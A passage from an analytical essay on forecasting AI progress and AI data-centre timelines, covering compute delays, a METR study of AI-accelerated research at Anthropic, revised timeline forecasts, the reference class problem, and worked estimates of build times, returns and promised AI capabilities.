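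How fast the algorithms improve is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year. The experiment leaves out secret methods, reinforcement learning and large models, so it probably understates what the leading companies achieve. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated an improvement of about threefold a year.

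The table compares these assumptions, with compute growing fourfold a year in every row.

| Assumption about algorithms | Progress in a year without new compute | Months behind if all new compute is six months late |
|---|---|---|
| Improve sixfold a year, whatever happens to compute | 56% of normal | 2.6 |
| Improve threefold a year, whatever happens to compute | 44% | 3.3 |
| Improve 1.9-fold a year, whatever happens to compute | 31% | 4.1 |
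| Improve sixfold a year, half of it due to growing compute | 28% | 4.3 |
| Depend on compute entirely (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker) | None | 6.0 |

In every row except the last, a delay in computing causes a shorter delay in capability. The shortfall in American data centre spending in mid-2026 was consistent with a delay of about three months, which by the same reasoning would delay models by one to three months.

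Late data centres could also set companies back more than the table implies, because some algorithmic improvements work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one design saves 10% in a small training run and makes a large one four times as efficient. Without larger runs, companies would not get the full gain. Davidson thinks the effect is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months at close to current scale.

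The other effect concerns the computing that a model uses when it answers. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, observes that some models now keep improving on a task when they have far more computing for it than they had in training. A shortage of data centres limits this directly, because few customers can then use an existing model at full strength.

These percentages measure the logarithm of effective compute, not usefulness. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature. A year at 56% of normal progress might therefore bring customers much more or much less than 56% of the usual gain.

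### Anthropic's speed-up and the forecasts for 2027

In November 2026, new evidence suggested that AI was speeding up the search for algorithms, which changed the debate about them. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's AECI score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

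METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, and guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Outsiders cannot check either claim properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculated how much research labour would have to increase to double the rate of progress. With the growth rates used above, normal progress is 3.18 a year in logarithms, so doubled progress is 6.36. Compute still contributes 1.39, so algorithms must contribute the other 4.97, about 2.8 times their usual amount. If research output is the square root of labour times experiment compute, labour has to rise by the square of 2.8, or nearly eightfold. Cotra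 allows for ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff estimate that AI speeds them up about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's figure, though the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed they were working faster than they were.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9. Under their most aggressive model, less than three months old, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

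They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI. Extending the recent trend in the models' research judgement, without further acceleration, gives July or September 2027. Other simple extrapolations give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

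The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them depend on METR's estimate or on staff reports of their own speed. The group's forecasts have also changed a lot in a year. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026. The forecasts barely changed in August but changed sharply in November.

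Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, suspects that people are changing their views because of evidence they should have taken into account months earlier. He agrees with the direction of the change, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running thread on the forum LessWrong, questions what METR measured. It points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited AI agents with that change, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted the same technique later and gained the same one-time doubling in its rate of improvement.

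dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This reading leaves room for AI to have helped, but by less than METR guessed.

If nostalgebraist is right, AI is not yet driving its own improvement, and the forecasts that depend on accelerating progress lose most of their support. The simplest forecast is less affected, since it only extends the current pace. But it still predicts that AI will replace researchers, and in OpenAI's internal data, agents fail at more than half of the tasks that take a researcher an afternoon. Given the record of driverless cars, a forecaster would expect AI to take longer to go from helping researchers to replacing them than it took to become able to help them.

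The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If Anthropic gained a single doubling from a new training method, its AECI score should keep rising by about 29 points a year. If AI is speeding up the research, the score should rise faster than that and keep accelerating, even if delayed data centres slow the growth of compute.

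## Where AI resembles and differs from the earlier cases, with a worked forecast

AI companies have only a few years' record of building campuses, earning revenue and making promises with deadlines. A forecaster who needs a longer record has to use older projects, and should rely on them less where they work differently. Seven features ought to affect cost, dates or returns.

### Seven features compared

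| | Railways | Nuclear plants | Solar farms | Space Shuttle | Fibre networks | AI campuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fixed route | Fixed | Any size | Fixed | Open | Open |
| Units | Repeated track, one-off tunnels | Mostly one-off | Repeated | One-off | Repeated | Repeated chips, often one-off power supply |
| Asset life | Many decades | Decades | Decades | 30 years | Decades | Chips 3–6 years, buildings decades |
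| Who bears the loss | Shareholders in the 1840s, mostly taxpayers now | Utilities, their customers, taxpayers | Owner | Taxpayers | Shareholders and lenders | Shareholders, increasingly lenders |
| Earns before it is finished | Line by line | No | Yes | No | Route by route | Building by building |
| Can stop midway | At a heavy loss | At a near-total loss | Yes | At a near-total loss | Partly | Partly |
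| Speeds its own development | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, for algorithms |

A railway between two towns has to reach the second town, so any extra cost appears in the final bill. An AI company that runs short of money can build six data halls instead of eight and still say it kept to its budget. This freedom to reduce scope should make cost overruns look smaller and dates easier to keep. OpenAI dropped its Abilene expansion after construction had begun, and Epoch AI warns that plans for the other Stargate sites could change too. NASA could not shrink Apollo's goal, so it spent more to keep the date.

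Building many copies of the same unit should reduce cost overruns, as solar farms show, but it helps less when the design is new. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation study of 44 "pioneer" process plants owned by firms such as 3M and Texaco. The plants cost more than twice their first estimates, and a year after start-up about half were producing less than 75% of their designed output. New chip generations bring back some of this risk. Core Scientific, for example, had to redesign part of its Denton site.

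A short asset life should lower returns and make delay more expensive. Fibre lasted long enough to pay off for later owners, but in the gigawatt calculation a campus no longer earns its owner 10% a year if its chips last three years instead of five.

**Who bears the loss.** The Channel tunnel suggests that people demand only slightly better forecasts when they risk their own money. Eurotunnel's shares more than tripled in the year and a half after the company first sold them in 1987. They fell by two-thirds when the cost overruns appeared, and by two-thirds again when the revenue forecasts proved just as wrong, which left the first buyers with roughly a third of their money. Because the tunnel was privately funded, investors bore the loss instead of taxpayers.

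**Early income.** A campus that opens in phases should earn a better return and suffer less from delay than one that opens all at once. Abilene's first building was running 14 months before its last. Phases also make a promised opening date ambiguous. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would start its first phase in March 2026 and finish in September 2027, so its "opening" could mean either of two dates 18 months apart.

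**Stopping midway.** Because builders can stop partway, AI campuses should avoid the extreme overruns of nuclear plants, but more of them should end up smaller than announced. However, Brandsaas and colleagues found that builders abandoned only a small share of data centre projects after construction began.

**Speeding its own development.** Launches that customers paid for helped SpaceX's engineers improve the rocket, but AI models do some of the engineering themselves, already writing code and running experiments for their successors. This should bring capability dates forward, so the megaproject record may be too pessimistic about them. It does little for construction dates, because better software does not shorten the wait for electrical transformers. It could also hurt data centre owners. If better algorithms let far fewer chips do the same work, rents will fall unless demand grows to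 match.

### The reference class problem

The main objection to reference class forecasting is that every project belongs to many classes, and each class gives a different answer. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) illustrates this long-known problem with the logician John Venn's example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. An insurer would estimate a longer life for him from the records of fifty-year-old Englishmen than from those of tuberculosis patients. Narrowing the class until it matches him in every respect does not help, because it would then contain only him.

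*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem, which many philosophers treat as a defect of frequentism, also arises for other theories of probability. Frequentism is the view that a probability is a frequency within some class. A theory that defines probability as a degree of belief can avoid the problem by accepting any consistent set of beliefs, but it then gives no reason to act on one set rather than another.

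Hájek answers that probability always depends on a condition. A campus has one chance of opening on time given that it costs $50 billion and another given that it depends on a new gas pipeline, and both can be correct. He concedes that this leaves open which probability to act on, and a lender still has to choose one.

The answers can be very far apart. Suppose a developer promises to finish a $50 billion campus 18 months after breaking ground. Finished projects of different kinds give these forecasts:

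| Reference class | Usual outcome | Forecast for the campus |
|---|---|---|
| Typical data centres, from Axios | 12–18 months | 12–18 months |
| American data centres over $250 million | Median of 18 months | 18 months |
| SpaceX missions | 40% longer than planned | 25 months |
| Railways | 48% longer than planned | 27 months |
| American data centres, adjusted for cost | 28 months at $50 billion | 28 months |
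| NASA missions | 57% longer than planned | 28 months |
| Nuclear plants | 35 months late | 53 months |

A developer could defend the promise with the first two rows, and an opponent could attack it with the last.

Forecasters have a looser version of the same problem. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed things he had heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and that the rest benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. Someone had told him that forecasters must use the outside view to predict when general AI will arrive because nobody has seen it happen. He thought this was backwards, since past cases help most when there are many of them.

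Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term "outside view" and naming the method instead. He reserves "reference class" for a good number of closely similar cases and calls anything weaker an analogy. By that standard, 258 transport projects are a reference class for the next railway but only an analogy for an AI campus. One reviewer of his post replied that people misuse many good concepts, and that remembering to take an outside view had often improved the reviewer's own judgement. Kokotajlo stood by his advice. The choice of word matters less than how many cases a forecaster has counted.

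### Ways to choose a class

Forecasters can stop themselves from picking whichever class gives the answer they want by stating a rule before they look at the results. In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed a statistical rule, which a University of Kent blog recommends because it lets people choose consistently. It treats each way of grouping past cases as a model and compares the models by Akaike's information criterion:

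AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

L is the probability that the fitted model gives to what happened, and k is the number of quantities the forecaster estimated. The model with the lowest AIC is preferred. Splitting cases into finer groups improves the fit, but each new group also raises k, so it lowers AIC only if the fit improves enough to offset that increase. In a large sample, an extra quantity lowers AIC if its estimate is more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero.

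In the Federal Reserve data, the effect of cost in the formula for construction time is 2.15 with a standard error of 0.11, or about 20 standard errors from zero, so a forecaster following the rule would take cost into account. The same forecaster would ignore cost when estimating the chance of abandonment. Builders abandoned 30% of the 169 large plans and 33% of all 1,711, a difference of less than one standard error, so the 33% is the better guide even for a large campus. But the rule can only be used to compare groupings of data someone has already collected. A forecaster who has data only on data centres can't use it to decide whether to consult the history of reactors.

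Another way is to score each class on past forecasts. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, did this with 21,808 American firms between 1950 and 2019. For each firm and year, they found earlier firms that resembled it in one respect, used the range of those firms' later sales growth as the forecast, and checked where the actual growth fell within that range. If the class is good, a tenth of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast, half fall below the median, and so on.

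Reference classes made up of firms in the same industry, which analysts usually use, gave the worst results for forecasts of one, three and five years. The best classes grouped firms whose profit margins had changed by a similar amount. So the obvious class can be a poor choice, and forecasters may not find out until they test it.

Theising later matched firms on several characteristics at once, which reduced the errors by 38% to 71%, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. These scores measure whether a forecast has the right spread, not how precise it is. A class that included every firm might score quite well but give an investor little information about any one of them.

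Amazon's case shows that even a well-tested reference class has limits. In 2018, 43 analysts expected its sales to grow by 14% to 23% the following year. Between 77% and 88% of the firms in its reference class had grown more slowly than that, and Theising and colleagues advised the analysts to question their optimism. Amazon's sales then grew by 20%. The reference class was a good reason to ask the analysts for evidence, which they turned out to have.

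Using several reference classes works best for someone who makes many forecasts. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that large numbers of predictions ease the problem, although no statistical method solves it for a single case. Suppose one lender groups campuses by cost and another by source of power. If they disagree about 50 campuses, they can later check whose forecasts were closer. A lender with only one campus cannot make that comparison and has to accept a wider range.

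### A forecast for a $50 billion campus

The forecaster first has to establish which milestone the developer's 18 months lead to. Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when the computers start running. In this forecast, "operational" means that the whole campus is running.

The Federal Reserve formula gives a base rate of 28 months for this cost. The correction formula then moves that figure toward the developer's plan, by an amount that depends on r, the correlation between plans and outcomes. With an r of 0.4, the estimate is:

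28 + 0.4 × (18 − 28) = 24 months

| r | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28 months |
| 0.2 | 26 months |
| 0.4 | 24 months |
| 0.6 | 22 months |
| 0.8 | 20 months |
| 1 | 18 months |

Estimating r properly would take planned and actual dates for dozens of large campuses. The best weight on the plan varies widely among the few known cases. It would have been about 0.8 or 0.9 for Colossus 2 and 0.6 for the first 50 MW at Nebius's New Jersey campus. If the New Mexico site opens in 2029, it will be later than even the base rate implies, and any weight on its plan would have made the forecast worse. The 0.4 used here is a judgement between these extremes. Because the formula corrects too little when most plans are too optimistic, 24 months is more likely to be too early than too late.

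The forecast also needs a range. Flyvbjerg describes the method as widening the forecaster's range toward that of the class, as well as moving the estimate. For large data centres in the Federal Reserve paper, the middle 80% of build times ran from 10 to 35 months, with an average of 20. Knowing the plan multiplies this spread by √(1 − r²), which is 0.92 when r is 0.4, so the range narrows by only 8%. An 80% range centred on 24 months runs from about 15 to 38 months, and the developer has roughly a one-in-four chance of finishing in the promised time. The true range is probably wider, since a $50 billion campus is likely to be less predictable than the much smaller projects in the sample.

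This forecast assumes that construction has begun. If the developer had only announced the campus, the forecaster would add 15 months for the usual wait before construction, for a total of 39 months, and allow a one-in-three chance that construction never starts. Developers once claimed that nearly 600 American projects would open in 2026, but SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) projected that only about 200 would.

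### Changing the estimate with new information

Suppose the forecaster learns that the campus has a contract for power. Building the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, but the average wait for a grid connection is four years, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*. In 2022 the wait was 12 to 18 months. A campus that asked for its connection on the day it broke ground could expect to wait about 48 months, even if its developer had promised an earlier date.

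The contract's effect on the estimate depends on how many campuses in the reference class had to wait for power. If a fifth of them took 48 months and the rest averaged 23, the overall average would be 28. Ruling out the slow fifth lowers the base rate from 28 months to 23 and the estimate from 24 to 21. But the one-fifth is an assumption, and many of the projects behind the formula began when connections were quicker, so perhaps hardly any of them waited. If so, the 28 months already describes campuses with power, and the estimate stays at 24. The contract therefore takes a few months off the estimate at most, while learning that the campus must wait for power would double it.

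A contract is also weaker evidence than a working substation, as the late gas pipeline for the New Mexico site shows.

If the developer has never built a data centre, the plan deserves less trust, so r should be lower. Flyvbjerg thinks optimism is most plausible as an explanation when people are making their first or second estimate. Halving r to 0.2 raises the forecast from 24 months to 26.

| What the forecaster knows | Base rate | r | Estimate |
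|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and promised date only | 28 months | 0.4 | 24 months |
| Power contracted | 23 months | 0.4 | 21 months |
| Developer has never built one | 28 months | 0.2 | 26 months |
| Power contracted, developer has never built one | 23 months | 0.2 | 22 months |
| No power contract, connection requested at groundbreaking | 48 months | 0 | 48 months |

A developer's experience is not a strong reason to expect a project to open on time. QTS, an established developer, has announced nearly 5 GW of projects since January 2024. Latitude Media reports that about a quarter of that capacity was still under construction despite QTS's promise to open it by the end of 2025. That share is close to the 26% of all projects due in 2025 that slipped into 2026.

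Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that any adjustment for a project's special features needs hard evidence, because otherwise it lets optimism back into the forecast. SynMax used satellite images of 138 American projects due in 2025 and found that the median build time had fallen by five months and that large sites took no longer than small ones. A developer could easily let optimism back in by using both findings to cut the 20-month average for large projects to 15 months, which would make the 18-month promise look cautious.

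But the 138 projects average 65 MW each (9 GW in total), whereas $50 billion buys about 1.2 GW. SynMax also left extreme delays out of its medians, and it sells construction forecasts. Its comparison of builders is more useful because it shows that a builder's most famous project is a poor guide to its next one. Meta completed the fastest project in the sample by putting chips in tents while the permanent buildings were still going up, yet its 11 projects took longer than the industry average.

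### Returns

The same procedure gives a rougher estimate of returns. By the gigawatt calculation, a 17% fall in income would cost the owner more than opening in 24 months instead of 18. Income depends on how fast AI companies' revenue grows.

Warren and Gildea calculated that revenue has to grow by 64% a year for two years to cover the data centres companies have committed to build. Theising's tables supply a base rate for growth like that. In the data on American firms, sales grew by more than 45% a year in only 7% of three-year periods and 4.4% of five-year periods. The average over three years, leaving out the most extreme cases, was 7% a year. With an r of 0.4, the correction gives:

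7 + 0.4 × (64 − 7) = 30% a year

After two years, revenue would cover about 63% of the cost of the committed data centres. If r were 0.8, revenue would grow 53% a year and cover 87%.

The set of all American firms is a poor reference class for AI companies. Most of the firms were small and growing slowly, whereas Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in a single quarter. Firms that had recently grown that fast would be a better class, but very few have done so with billions of dollars in revenue. But the data also overstate growth, because firms that failed dropped out of the sample and only 90% of firms remained after three years.

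The procedure most needs data on finished cases. Colossus 1, one of the oldest large AI campuses, will turn five only in the summer of 2029. Until campuses like it reach the end of their chips' lives, nobody can compare their promised returns with what the owners earned, so any value of r is a guess.

### A promised ability

Suppose an AI company promises that within 12 months its model will settle insurance claims without human review. The seven driverless car promises are the closest record of this kind, and none came true on time. A common rule for small samples adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives:

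(0 + 1) / (7 + 2) = 11%

OpenAI met its target date for an AI research intern, by its own definition. Adding that case raises the chance to 2 in 10. One case nearly doubles the estimate, so the reference class is too small to rely on, and it is also a biased sample.

The correction formula cannot produce a date from this record either. Most of the driverless promises remain unfulfilled, so their final delays are unknown, and the average delay of the fulfilled ones would be too short. On some tests, AI has instead arrived earlier than forecast. Models won Olympiad gold ten years before the superforecasters' median date. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) says that reference class forecasting does not apply to radically different designs. A model that helps to build its successor may be such a design.

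The forecaster can still split the promise into two parts. Recent trends in test scores are a reasonable guide to when the model will settle most sample claims correctly, and 12 months may be enough for that. The second part, removing the reviewers, is more like taking the driver out of a car. Waymo spread slowly beyond Phoenix, so an insurer should allow years between a good test score and letting the model work unsupervised.
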